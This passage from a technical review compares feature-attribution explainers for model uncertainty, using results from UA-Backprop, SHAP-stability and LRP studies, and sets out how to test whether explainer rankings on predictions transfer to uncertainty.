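Finally, they wanted the scores to add up to the uncertainty and to form clear regions instead of scattered dots. UA-Backprop always meets the first requirement because each logit's map is scaled to add up to 1, but a random map scaled the same way would meet it too. Clear regions are easier to read, but scattered scores can still be faithful if the network responds to scattered pixels.

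Wang and colleagues left out LRP because they saw no direct way to extend it from output values to variation in outputs. Bley and colleagues later extended it to variance with their covariance method.

### The blurring test

The main test used ensembles of five networks and four collections of images: handwritten digits, street-view house numbers (SVHN), and small colour photographs in 10 and 100 classes (CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100). Wang and colleagues took the 500 images with the highest epistemic uncertainty from each collection, or 100 for digits. They blurred the highest-scoring pixels in order and measured

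$$\mathrm{URR}(t)=\frac1N\sum_{x}\max_{i\le t}\left(1-\frac{U(x_i)}{U(x)}\right),$$

where $N$ is the number of images and $x_i$ is image $x$ after $i$ pixels have been blurred. They reported medians in place of averages, because blurring made some images more uncertain. They also chose the blur width separately for each image to make its uncertainty as low as possible. The test therefore records the best reduction each map can achieve and ignores any later increase. Random maps still scored only 0.023 on digits and 0.011 on SVHN.

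The table shows the largest reduction after blurring up to 2% of the pixels. The last column averages the results for 2% and 5% over all four collections. Higher values are better.

| Method | Digits | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | SVHN | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UA-Backprop with FullGrad | 0.648 | 0.629 | 0.195 | 0.625 | 0.607 |
| Blur Integrated Gradients | 0.305 | 0.693 | 0.184 | 0.762 | 0.581 |
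| FullGrad | 0.691 | 0.555 | 0.156 | 0.565 | 0.574 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.434 | 0.632 | 0.159 | 0.649 | 0.559 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.601 | 0.566 | 0.154 | 0.575 | 0.558 |
| Grad | 0.506 | 0.578 | 0.165 | 0.555 | 0.541 |
| δ-CLUE | 0.625 | 0.415 | 0.073 | 0.146 | 0.398 |
| CLUE | 0.614 | 0.291 | 0.074 | 0.171 | 0.394 |

Grad is the size of the slope alone, and SmoothGrad averages it over noisy copies of the image. The paper's claim that UA-Backprop "consistently outperforms" Grad, SmoothGrad, FullGrad and Integrated Gradients is true only of the first two. FullGrad beat it on digits, and Integrated Gradients beat it on SVHN.

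UA-Backprop's first place also depends on including the digit images. On the three colour collections alone, Blur Integrated Gradients averages 0.637, ahead of UA-Backprop at 0.560. The test blurs pixels, so it may favour Blur Integrated Gradients, which starts from a blurred image. However, the same explainer ranked near the bottom on a similar test in Perez and colleagues' results.

Integrated Gradients may have done badly on digits because Wang and colleagues started it from a white image, so fully white pixels in a stroke scored zero. The comparison also left out the more certain baseline, which had raised the method's score on digits from 0.508 to 0.872 in Perez and colleagues' test.

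In a second experiment, Wang and colleagues created a known source of uncertainty by replacing a patch of 10 by 10 pixels in each colour image with the same patch from a random training image. They kept the 200 images whose uncertainty rose most and drew a box of the same size where each map's average score was highest. The overlap between this box and the real patch, as a share of the area covered by either, averaged 0.311 for UA-Backprop, 0.289 for FullGrad, 0.217 for Blur Integrated Gradients and 0.160 for Integrated Gradients. Integrated Gradients came last, though it had come third of eight in the blurring test on the same three collections. Searching for a box favours maps with continuous regions, which may explain part of its lower rank. Even UA-Backprop's overlap exceeded one half in only 26% of images.

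In a third experiment, the researchers used the maps to direct the attention of new networks trained on few images. UA-Backprop led to the highest average accuracy, 51.4%, followed by Integrated Gradients at 50.7%. Networks trained without maps averaged 48.8%. An explainer's ranking on uncertainty therefore changed with the test, even within one paper.

### The explainer inside UA-Backprop

UA-Backprop's last step is an ordinary explanation of class scores, so its success does not show that the choice of explainer is unimportant. Wang and colleagues tried four explainers in that place on digits and SVHN. The table sets the results beside those from applying the explainer directly to the uncertainty, again after blurring up to 2% of the pixels:

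| Explainer | Digits, direct | Digits, in UA-Backprop | SVHN, direct | SVHN, in UA-Backprop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FullGrad | 0.691 | 0.648 | 0.565 | 0.625 |
| Grad | 0.506 | 0.519 | 0.555 | 0.611 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.434 | 0.611 | 0.649 | 0.529 |
| Gradient × Input | – | 0.673 | – | 0.549 |

Across the six pairs, UA-Backprop improved the score by an average of 0.024. After blurring up to 5% of the pixels, the average improvement was only 0.003. Within UA-Backprop, the best and worst explainers differed by 0.154 on digits and 0.096 on SVHN, so the choice of explainer mattered more than whether it was used with UA-Backprop or applied directly.

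Wang and colleagues did not test whether explainers that describe class scores better also work better inside UA-Backprop, because they did not grade their four explainers on class scores. The explainers' order on digits had a rank correlation of zero with their order on SVHN, so no single ranking on predictions could match both. Four explainers are too few to settle the matter.

UA-Backprop's own scaling also contributed to its results. Without this scaling, its score fell from 0.648 to 0.471 on digits and from 0.629 to 0.518 on CIFAR-10, both below direct FullGrad's scores. The researchers tuned the scaling constants on CIFAR-10 and used other values for digits, while FullGrad ran with its default settings.

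Most later work went back to adapting ordinary explainers, which Schiller and colleagues described in 2026 as the predominant approach. In a recent example, Jeong and colleagues applied FullGrad, Integrated Gradients and SHAP to "belief", the evidence a classifier has for its prediction, and tested the maps by removing pixels. FullGrad came first on all four of their image collections, which included digits, CIFAR-10 and SVHN. In Wang and colleagues' blurring test of uncertainty explanations, direct FullGrad beat Integrated Gradients on digits, by 0.691 to 0.434, but lost to it on CIFAR-10 and SVHN. Of these three collections, only digits had the same order for predictions and uncertainty. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different networks and different ways of removing pixels, which may explain some of the mismatch.

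## Are explanations of predictions less reliable where the model is uncertain?

People mostly want uncertainty explained for inputs on which the model is unusually uncertain. If a test of prediction explainers averages over all inputs, an explainer can score well because it handles the many easy cases, even if it does badly on the uncertain ones. The covariance method and the method Wang and colleagues used on the lung-cancer model would then both build their uncertainty attributions from poor explanations. The second method multiplies each feature's uncertainty score by its importance to the prediction, so if the explainer wrongly halves the importance of smoking, the final uncertainty score for smoking halves too.

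### Explanations become less stable

In *Uncertainty Gating for Cost-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Mikriukov, Montavon and Höhne (2026) tested whether a model's epistemic uncertainty could be used to predict that an explanation will be poor before computing it. Explaining a prediction with LIME takes thousands of model evaluations per input, while estimating uncertainty with Monte Carlo dropout takes perhaps 50. For a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, the uncertainty estimate takes almost no extra computation because it is the variance of the trees' predicted probabilities.

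The researchers sorted wines, dry beans and rice grains into thirds by this uncertainty and drew 50 inputs from each third. They added slight noise to each input ten times and measured how stable SHAP's feature ranking was. On every dataset and at every noise level, the rankings were a little less stable for the middle third than for the least uncertain third, and much less stable for the most uncertain third.

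A larger test pooled 500 inputs per dataset at ten noise levels. It counted an explanation as stable if its rank correlation with the original was at least 0.7. The paper's precision and recall figures imply these shares of stable explanations:

| Dataset | All inputs | More certain half | More uncertain half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wine | 64% | 74% | 55% |
| Dry beans | 81% | 100% | 63% |
| Rice | 88% | 100% | 75% |

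Part of the gap comes from the noise, which makes an input both more uncertain and harder to explain consistently. The same problem affects the paper's main correlations, which compare average uncertainty with average stability across noise levels. On photographs of tomato leaves the correlation was −1.0, but that shows only that uncertainty rose and stability fell steadily as the noise increased. The test with thirds is better evidence because every group received the same noise.

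Unstable explanations can still be faithful. The researchers explained the forests with TreeSHAP, which is exact, so none of the instability came from random sampling. If a forest's behaviour changes abruptly between two similar wines, a faithful explanation has to change too.

### Removing the top features

To test faithfulness, Mikriukov and colleagues took the 50 least uncertain inputs, the 50 most uncertain and 50 chosen at random. They replaced up to five of SHAP's highest-ranked features with their median values in the training data, then measured the squared change in the prediction's log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. The change was substantially larger for the least uncertain inputs than for the other two groups, and it was minimal for the most uncertain. The paper plots these results but does not report the numbers. They concluded that SHAP does not reliably find the important features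 when the model is uncertain.

However, replacing features may simply change an uncertain prediction less. Suppose a model gives a wine with median features a 65% chance of being good, a second wine 95% and a third 55%. Their log-odds are 0.62, 2.94 and 0.20. Replacing every feature with its median would change the second wine's log-odds by 2.33 and the third's by 0.42. The second wine's squared change is about 30 times the third's, however good the explanations are.

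Strong influences can also cancel. If alcohol adds 2 to a wine's log-odds and acidity subtracts 2, removing both leaves the prediction unchanged, even though scores of 2 and −2 are correct. If both features add 2, removing them lowers the log-odds by 4.

The uncertainty measure makes this problem likely. Probabilities that average $p$ cannot have a variance above $p(1-p)$. The forest's average variance on the wine data was 0.083, and a wine with that variance must have a predicted probability between about 0.09 and 0.91. At a variance of 0.2, the range narrows to 0.28 to 0.72. The most uncertain group therefore cannot contain very confident predictions.

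Log-odds widen the gap further. A fall from 99% to 95% is a change of 1.65 in log-odds, but a fall from 55% to 51% is a change of only 0.16. Mikriukov and colleagues chose this scale because important changes in very confident predictions barely show up as changes in probability. The choice is sensible for those predictions, but it makes comparisons with uncertain ones harder to interpret.

The design does not rule out this rival explanation, because the random group consists of random inputs, not randomly chosen features, and the paper describes no adjustment for the starting log-odds. Removing random features from the same uncertain inputs would have shown whether SHAP's choices were better than chance for those inputs.

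### Credit for noise features

In another experiment, Mikriukov and colleagues added features of pure random noise to each dataset and retrained the models. They used up to ten noise features per original feature with random forests, and up to three with logistic regression. They then measured the original features' share of the total SHAP score, the relevance mass accuracy described earlier. This share was consistently highest for the least uncertain inputs. For the most uncertain inputs, a substantial part of the score moved to the noise features, and randomly chosen inputs fell in between. These results, too, appear only in a graph.

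A share depends less on how far the prediction is from the average, but this experiment still only partly avoids the problem with the removal test. For example, if the original features contribute 4.5 in total and the noise features 0.5, the original features' share is 90%. If the original features' contribution shrinks to 1 while the noise stays at 0.5, their share falls to 67%, even though both explanations may be correct.

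SHAP may also be right to give noise features credit. They contain no information about wine quality, but a model can learn chance patterns in them during training, so that they affect its predictions. In logistic regression, for instance, each noise feature has the same weight for every input. If the features are independent, its Shapley value for the log-odds is that weight times the feature's difference from its average. A high score for noise then reflects a fault in the model rather than in the explainer.

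The experiments by Mikriukov and colleagues are therefore better evidence about the data than about the model. Where the forest is uncertain, people should trust SHAP less as a guide to what makes a wine good, but they have less reason to doubt its explanation of why the forest gave a particular probability.

### Too little data or mixed classes?

More training data should help if explanations are unstable because of epistemic uncertainty, but not if the cause is aleatoric. Zhu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Explanations Through Uncertainty Decomposition*, separated the two. They used SHAP to explain a classifier that predicts from the seven most similar training examples, and measured how much each explanation changed when the input changed slightly. They correlated this instability with aleatoric uncertainty, first on all test inputs and then without the 30% that had the highest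 epistemic uncertainty. Averaged over their ten datasets, the correlations were:

| Source of the uncertainty estimates | All inputs | Without the most epistemically uncertain 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest training examples | 0.21 | 0.43 |
| Distance from the centre of each class | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| Random forest | 0.32 | 0.27 |

SHAP was therefore less stable where classes mix, even after the inputs with the least support from the data were removed. Removing them clearly strengthened the link only for the first estimator, whose correlation rose from −0.31 to 0.52 on a dataset of 178 wines.

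Part of the link between uncertainty and unreliable explanations comes from the classifier. When all seven neighbours belong to one class, a slight change in the input usually has no effect on the prediction. Where classes mix, the same change can replace one neighbour with another from a different class. This abruptly shifts a probability by one-seventh, and a faithful explanation would change abruptly too.

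These results also complicate the findings of Mikriukov and colleagues. If every tree in a forest predicted exactly 0 or 1, the variance among trees would be $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the share of trees predicting 1. This variance would be high wherever classes mix, no matter how many examples there are. What they measured as epistemic uncertainty may therefore be partly aleatoric.

Zhu and colleagues propose withholding feature attributions where epistemic uncertainty is high and telling the user that the model lacks training for such cases. They support this partly with an example from a dataset on types of glass. SHAP gave the most importance to barium and refractive index for the most uncertain sample, which was an outlier on both features. They argue that these features therefore don't represent the sample well. But the unusual barium content may be why the model made its prediction, just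 as a home's unusual floor area can strongly affect its predicted price. The example shows that the model had little basis for its prediction, but it doesn't show that SHAP described the model wrongly.

### Two readings of the same variation

Researchers often treat variation among explanations as a sign that the explanations are unreliable. *Sanity Checks for Explanation Uncertainty* (2024), for example, explains a prediction with each member of an ensemble and reports the mean and standard deviation of every feature's score. It calls this "explanation uncertainty", as distinct from "uncertainty explanation", which aims to explain the uncertainty of a prediction. But the squares of these standard deviations are the diagonal entries of the covariance matrix that Bley and colleagues use to explain the ensemble's uncertainty.

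Both readings can be right. In the earlier LRP example, the five copies of the house-price model agreed about location but disagreed about floor area. As a measure of reliability, their disagreement means that floor area adds about $120,000 to the price, give or take $21,000. As an explanation of uncertainty, it means that floor area accounts for the whole variance of 450.

Explanations sometimes disagree even when predictions agree. Suppose the explanation of one network attributes $80,000 of a house's price to floor area and $40,000 to the number of rooms, and the explanation of another network does the reverse. Each feature's score has a variance of 400 (in thousands of dollars, squared), so neither score reliably shows how much the feature matters. But the two networks predict the same price, so there is no predictive uncertainty to explain. The covariance between the scores is −400,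 which brings each feature's marginal score to zero, whereas the diagonal summary would wrongly give 400 for each feature.

Variation among models therefore explains predictive uncertainty only if the explainer meets Schiller and colleagues' two conditions, conservation and linearity, and the interactions are included. When these conditions fail, the variation can still measure how reliable an explanation is. *But Are You Sure?* notes that two nearly optimal models may have very different explanations, so it constructs sets of explanations that contain the optimal model's explanation with high probability. Because the goal is to find one correct explanation, disagreement among models is a reason for caution.

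Explanations can also vary when there is only one model. Hill, Masoomi and colleagues (2024), in *Boundary-Aware Uncertainty for Feature Attribution Explainers*, separate variation due to the explainer's approximation error from variation due to a complicated decision boundary, the line between a classifier's classes. In their example, two patients with similar cholesterol and sodium levels get the same diagnosis but different top features because the boundary is jagged. When the researchers simplified a credit model, their measure of explanation uncertainty fell from 2.665 to 0.250. Neither source involves disagreement among models, so neither can explain an ensemble's variance.

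In 2023, *Uncertainty in Additive Feature Attribution methods* reported almost no correlation between a feature's score and the uncertainty of that score: 0.128 on diabetes records and 0.010 on synthetic data. The study ran each explainer 100 times on one fixed model, so it measured only the explainer's randomness. The result therefore doesn't show whether the features behind a prediction are also the ones that make it uncertain. The correlation as defined also uses signed scores, so it can miss a link between a score's size and its spread. For example, scores of −2, 0 and 2 with spreads of 2, 0 and 2 have a correlation of zero, even though the scores further from zero vary more.

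The same study found that in about 94% of cases, the explanation of an input varied less between runs than the explanation of the nearest point on the decision boundary, where the classifier is least sure of the class. Explanations were also unstable when several boundary points were about equally close to the input, because different runs of LIME sampled different parts of the boundary. Neither the model nor the input changed between runs, so this variation makes the explanations unreliable. If LIME is run separately for each network, the covariance method's error could therefore be largest on uncertain inputs, which are the ones people most want explained.

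*Uncertainty Quantification of Surrogate Explanations* describes a way to separate two sources of variation in LIME's explanations. When LIME explains the average of an ensemble's predictions, the explanations vary only because of sampling. They also vary because the models disagree if a randomly chosen member of the ensemble makes each prediction instead.

### What an average score can hide

Mikriukov and colleagues also measured stability for two combinations of model and explainer, a random forest with TreeSHAP and a neural network with LIME. They report the average for all inputs and for the more certain half, from which the average for the other half follows (higher is better):

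| Dataset and explainer | All inputs | More certain half | More uncertain half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wine, TreeSHAP | 0.740 | 0.777 | 0.703 |
| Wine, LIME | 0.747 | 0.725 | 0.769 |
| Dry beans, TreeSHAP | 0.821 | 0.937 | 0.705 |
| Dry beans, LIME | 0.635 | 0.692 | 0.578 |
| Rice, TreeSHAP | 0.879 | 0.965 | 0.793 |
| Rice, LIME | 0.751 | 0.811 | 0.691 |

On the wine dataset, TreeSHAP and LIME were almost equally stable on average, but TreeSHAP was more stable on the half where the model was certain, and LIME was more stable on the half where it was uncertain. On the other datasets, TreeSHAP was more stable in both halves, but its lead was smaller where the model was uncertain. The two explainers were applied to different models, so the reversal on wine may not be due to the explainers. Still, it shows that an overall average can hide a difference that matters for explaining uncertainty.

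The removal test covered only SHAP, so these studies don't show whether the faithfulness ranking of explainers also changes. Comparing several explainers on the same uncertain inputs would be fairer than comparing certain inputs with uncertain ones, because every explainer would be explaining the same predictions. The small changes in those predictions might still make it hard to tell good explainers from bad ones.

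Anyone choosing an explainer for uncertainty attributions should therefore check its score on uncertain inputs, not just its overall average. Even a good score there wouldn't guarantee good uncertainty attributions, because small errors can still be larger than the disagreement between models. If the ranking that Bley and colleagues found on highly uncertain inputs differed from a ranking on predictions averaged over all inputs, the cause might be the choice of inputs rather than the switch from predictions to uncertainty.

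## How could the relationship be tested directly?

A rough first test could use existing results, comparing how a benchmark ranks explainers on predictions with how other studies rank them on uncertainty. A proper test would grade the same explainers on both the predictions and the uncertainty estimates of the same model.

### Recent rankings on predictions

Two earlier resources, CLEVR-XAI and OpenXAI, both from 2022, were built for explanations of predictions. CLEVR-XAI is an image benchmark with known correct regions. *Identifying Drivers of Predictive Aleatoric Uncertainty* (Iversen et al.) takes its accuracy measures from that benchmark. OpenXAI is a toolkit for comparing explainers.

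More recently, Katakam (2026), in *AGOP-IxG*, tested explainers on tables. The networks sorted cases into three classes using 20 features, of which only five or six affected the class. Because the functions behind the classes were known, Katakam could calculate each feature's correct score for every case. The table gives the average rank correlation with those scores (higher is better):

| Explainer | Linear task | Nonlinear task | Interaction task |
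|---|---|---|---|
| AGOP-IxG | 0.707 | 0.516 | 0.534 |
| SHAP | 0.642 | 0.511 | 0.466 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.559 | 0.403 | 0.432 |
| Gradient × Input | 0.521 | 0.400 | 0.431 |
| LIME | 0.696 | 0.358 | 0.230 |

AGOP-IxG is Katakam's own method, a version of Gradient × Input that first filters the slopes using patterns found across the training data. LIME fits a linear model, which would explain why it beat the other standard explainers on the linear task and came last on the other two tasks.

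LIME's drop in rank suggests how a good explainer of predictions could explain uncertainty poorly. In Iversen and colleagues' synthetic tabular data, the mean is a linear function of the features and the noise is a polynomial. They did not test LIME, but if it behaved there as it did in Katakam's study, it would rank near the top on a network's mean output and near the bottom on the same network's variance output.

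Katakam also tested the methods on two real datasets by replacing the top features with their averages, retraining the network and recording how far accuracy fell. All five methods scored about 0.4, with scores within 0.007 of each other on income records and within 0.009 on credit-card records. AGOP-IxG, which had the highest rank correlation on every synthetic task, came last on the income records. Even for predictions alone, an explainer's ranking can therefore change with the data and the test.

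The survey *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) reports that Integrated Gradients and Gradient × Input often had low faithfulness scores on satellite images and climate-model data. Occlusion, which covers parts of the input and records the effect, generally did well. But some methods scored well when the test removed the most important pixels first and badly when it started with the least important.

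LRP is hard to rank because it is a family of rules with adjustable settings. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) tested several of these rules on a vision transformer, an image network built from attention layers. Changing only how LRP passed relevance through those layers raised its localisation score from 0.624 to 0.711. One adapted LRP rule beat every other method in that comparison, but that result may not hold for LRP with other settings.

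### When the reference decides the winner

In *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026) compared LRP, Gradient × Input, Integrated Gradients and SHAP on the same network. Their results did not produce a single ranking of the methods. The network forecast the Lorenz-63 system, three equations that are a standard example of chaos in weather science. The researchers calculated three reference explanations from the equations alone: the slope, the slope multiplied by the input, and the slope averaged along a path from a baseline.

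Each kind of explainer agreed most closely with the reference built like it. Gradient × Input and LRP matched the second reference, and Integrated Gradients and SHAP matched the third. The sizes of their scores correlated at 0.86 to 0.99 with the matching reference (excluding one LRP rule), but at 0.19 to 0.33 with the other group's reference.

A careless choice of reference could therefore create the appearance of transfer or hide it. Suppose a study graded explanations of predictions against slope times input and explanations of uncertainty against the path average. Gradient × Input would tend to score higher on the first and Integrated Gradients on the second, even if the quality of neither explainer had changed. If the study used slope times input for both, Gradient × Input would have the advantage in both comparisons. A test that only asks which region or which features matter is less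 prone to this problem, because it doesn't share a formula with any explainer.

### The published rankings side by side

The next table leaves out LIME. The prediction rankings come from Katakam and, for images, from the survey. For uncertainty, the ensemble and dropout rows are averages over the seven datasets of Bley and colleagues, the wine and single-digit rows come from Schiller and colleagues, and the variance-output rows come from Iversen and colleagues.

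| Data and model | Explained | Order, best first |
|---|---|---|
| Tables: three synthetic tasks | Prediction | SHAP, Integrated Gradients, Gradient × Input |
| Tables: credit-card records | Prediction | SHAP, Integrated Gradients, Gradient × Input |
| Tables: income records | Prediction | Integrated Gradients, Gradient × Input, SHAP |
| Tables: deep ensembles, direct application | Uncertainty | LRP, SHAP, Integrated Gradients, Gradient × Input |
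| Tables: dropout, direct application | Uncertainty | LRP, Integrated Gradients, Gradient × Input, SHAP |
| Tables: wine, dropout, covariance method | Uncertainty | LRP, Integrated Gradients, Gradient × Input, SHAP |
| Tables: variance output | Uncertainty | SHAP, then Integrated Gradients and LRP about level |
| Images: satellite and climate data | Prediction | Integrated Gradients and Gradient × Input often low |
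| Images: two digits, variance output | Uncertainty | LRP, SHAP, Integrated Gradients |
| Images: single digits, covariance method | Uncertainty | All four nearly level on flipping |

On tabular data, SHAP, Integrated Gradients and Gradient × Input rank in the same two orders for explaining predictions as for explaining uncertainty. The prediction ranking from the synthetic tasks matches the uncertainty ranking from deep ensembles perfectly, but its rank correlation with the ranking from dropout is −0.5. Anyone could therefore support either conclusion by choosing which rankings to compare. Even the perfect match is weak evidence, because three explainers have only six possible orders and would match by chance one time in six.

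Integrated Gradients outperforms Gradient × Input in every table row that includes both, but often by less than the measurement error. On Katakam's interaction task, the two scored 0.432 and 0.431, and each varied by about 0.003 between runs. For images, the survey's low scores for Integrated Gradients are consistent with its last place on two-digit images, but not with the near tie on single digits.

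The studies also differ in ways that could produce a match or a mismatch by themselves. Katakam graded only cases that the network had classified correctly, with an average confidence of about 0.99, whereas Bley and colleagues graded the most uncertain cases. For SHAP, Katakam used DeepSHAP, Bley and colleagues used sampled orderings, and Iversen and colleagues used KernelSHAP in their tabular tests. Katakam graded explanations against correct scores that describe the data, while feature flipping tests which features affect the model's output.

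### One network, both outputs

MNIST+U suits a direct test because the correct region is marked for both outputs: the white digit for the mean and the grey digit for the noise. Iversen and colleagues have published the images and code, and their split includes 100,000 test images.

Researchers could train the network several times from different random seeds and check that its mean predictions are accurate and its variances match its errors. Before seeing any results, they would fix each explainer's settings, including the baseline, the LRP rule and the number of samples. They would then run every explainer on both the mean and the variance for the same images, and measure how much of each explanation falls on the correct digit. Each explainer would get one score for predictions and one for uncertainty, and the rank correlation between the two sets of scores would measure how far explainers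 that do well on predictions also do well on uncertainty.

Only LRP has been graded on explaining both predictions and uncertainty so far, so the easiest useful experiment is to run SHAP and Integrated Gradients on the mean output of the existing network. DeepSHAP's share on the correct digit had a standard deviation of 0.28 between images, so only 1,000 images would be needed to estimate its average to within about 0.02.

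Swapping the digits' colours in half the images and letting the two outputs share hidden layers would make the test harder and more informative. For tables, the researchers' data generator already allows some features to affect both the mean and the noise. Experimenters who use this option would have to calculate each feature's correct share from the formula, as Katakam did.

A second test could use ensembles and the public code of Schiller and colleagues. The covariance method already explains every sampled prediction, so averaging those explanations explains the average prediction with almost no extra computation. Schiller and colleagues show prediction and uncertainty attributions side by side for the same digits.

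Four of their measures work on both sides: flipping, repeatability, input stability and complexity. Only flipping measures faithfulness.

Computing time is not an obstacle for tabular data. SHAP, the slowest method in Katakam's benchmark, took about 33 seconds for each synthetic test set of up to about 920 cases.

### How many explainers are enough?

If $d$ is the difference between an explainer's two ranks, the rank correlation for $n$ explainers without ties is

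$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)} .$$

Five explainers can be ranked in 120 ways. Only one ranking matches a given ranking exactly and only one reverses it, so a perfect match has a two-sided p-value of 2/120, or 0.017. Swapping two explainers that are next to each other in the ranking lowers the correlation to 0.9. Four rankings give 0.9 and four more give −0.9, so the p-value rises to 10/120, or 0.083. A study of five explainers could therefore miss the usual 0.05 threshold because two nearly equal explainers swapped places.

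| Independent explainers | Smallest correlation with p below 0.05 |
|---|---|
| 4 | None, even for a perfect match |
| 5 | 1.00 |
| 6 | 0.886 |
| 8 | 0.738 |
| 10 | 0.648 |

By a standard approximation, a study needs about 10 independent explainers for an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.8, and about 20 if the true correlation is 0.6.

A positive correlation on all of six independent datasets would happen by chance about once in 64 times, so it would be fair evidence that these five explainers rank similarly for predictions and uncertainty on data of this kind. It would not show that the same holds for other explainers. To test the general claim, a researcher would randomly reassign the uncertainty grades among the explainers, moving each explainer's grades from all datasets as a set. Five explainers allow only 120 such reassignments, so the p-value can't fall below 1/120 however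 many datasets the study includes.

The correlation also has to be calculated within each dataset. Suppose that in an easy dataset, explainer A scores 0.9 on predictions and 0.7 on uncertainty, while explainer B scores 0.8 on both. In a hard dataset, A scores 0.5 on predictions and 0.3 on uncertainty, while B scores 0.4 on both. A is better than B on predictions and worse on uncertainty in both datasets, but pooling the four pairs of scores gives a correlation of 0.88 because every score is higher in the easy dataset.

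One very poor explainer can have a similar effect. If it ranks last on both tasks and the other four are ranked at random, the expected rank correlation is still 0.5. Random attributions are useful for showing how a failing explainer scores, but the researchers should exclude them from the correlation. They should also recalculate it with each explainer left out in turn.

### Why variants don't count as new explainers

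Adding near-copies of explainers is an easy way to lengthen the list, but it adds almost no information. Suppose five explainers have a rank correlation of 0.9, and a researcher adds a near-copy of each, such as Integrated Gradients with twice as many steps. The correlation across all ten is still 0.90, but the usual formula now gives a p-value below 0.001 instead of 0.083.

Methods with different names can also give similar results. On the Lorenz-63 network, Higgs and colleagues found a correlation of 0.95 between the scores of Gradient × Input and two LRP rules. The correlation with a third rule was 0.68. They also cite earlier regression studies in which Integrated Gradients and SHAP gave almost identical results when they used the same baseline.

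*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) gives a similar example. It lists one shared result for SHAP, Integrated Gradients and a third method on a linear model. On a neural network, SHAP scored 0.279 for faithfulness and Integrated Gradients scored 0.278.

In the worst case, the five standard explainers count as only three: Gradient × Input with LRP, Integrated Gradients with SHAP, and LIME. Even if two rankings of three explainers matched perfectly, the two-sided p-value would be 2/6, or 0.33. The effective number is probably higher than three, since LRP clearly outscored Gradient × Input in Bley and colleagues' larger networks.

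Different settings of one explainer are still worth testing, because a user who tunes the baseline or the LRP rule on predictions needs to know whether the same choice improves uncertainty attributions. The analysis should treat those settings as members of one family.

### What has to stay the same

The explanations of uncertainty should be constructed the same way for every explainer. If one explainer were applied directly and another used the diagonal of the covariance matrix, their ranking could reflect that difference. A full study would repeat the ranking for direct application and for each covariance summary, and report the results separately. For a variance output, it should also apply the explainers to both the variance and its logarithm. Gradient × Input ranks the features identically for both, because the two gradients differ only by a common factor, but SHAP and Integrated Gradients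 may not.

The study should test sampling-based explainers in two runs. In the first, each explainer gets the same number of model evaluations, which shows what a user can expect from a given amount of computation. In the second, each gets enough samples for repeated explanations to agree. If SHAP ranked low on uncertainty in the first run and high in the second, the low rank would be due to sampling error, not the Shapley formula. For the covariance method, the study should also compare drawing new samples for each network with using the same samples for all of them.

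When an explanation differs from the known truth, the network itself may be at fault. In the study by Higgs and colleagues, the forecasts explained 99.99% of the variance, yet the explanations could depart most from the physical references where the forecasts were best. The researchers argue that errors grow slowly in stable parts of the system, so a network can forecast well there without having learned how each input matters. Accurate means and well-calibrated variances therefore don't prove that a network uses the right inputs, so a direct test should use flipping as well as the known-truth grades.

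### Reading the result

The researchers should decide in advance what would count as an answer. A clearly positive average correlation within datasets would be good support for transfer if it appeared in both the known-truth grades and flipping. It should also hold after a change of construction and after the removal of any one family of explainers. A correlation close to zero or below would count against transfer only if its margin of error were narrow and each list of grades stayed much the same when the networks were retrained. If a study of five explainers found a correlation of 0.4, the researchers should conclude that it was too small to give an answer.

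A single correlation can also hide transfer that holds only within families. For example, a study might rank three LRP rules and three versions of SHAP, first on predictions and then on uncertainty. If one family takes the top three places on predictions and the other takes them on uncertainty, but the order within each family stays the same, the overall correlation is −0.54, although the correlation within each family is 1. If the same family takes the top three places both times but the order within each family reverses, the overall correlation is +0.54. The study should therefore report the correlation within each family and the order of the family averages. In the first case, results on predictions would help to choose among versions of SHAP but not between SHAP and LRP.

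How much worse an explanation gets when a user picks the wrong method may matter more to that user than the correlation. If someone chose SHAP over Integrated Gradients and Gradient × Input because of its results on Katakam's synthetic tasks, it would match the best of the three on deep ensembles in Bley and colleagues' averages for direct application. With dropout, its flipping score would be 0.016 worse than the best. With the covariance method and dropout on wine quality, it would be 0.100 worse, and the feature rankings would be close to random.
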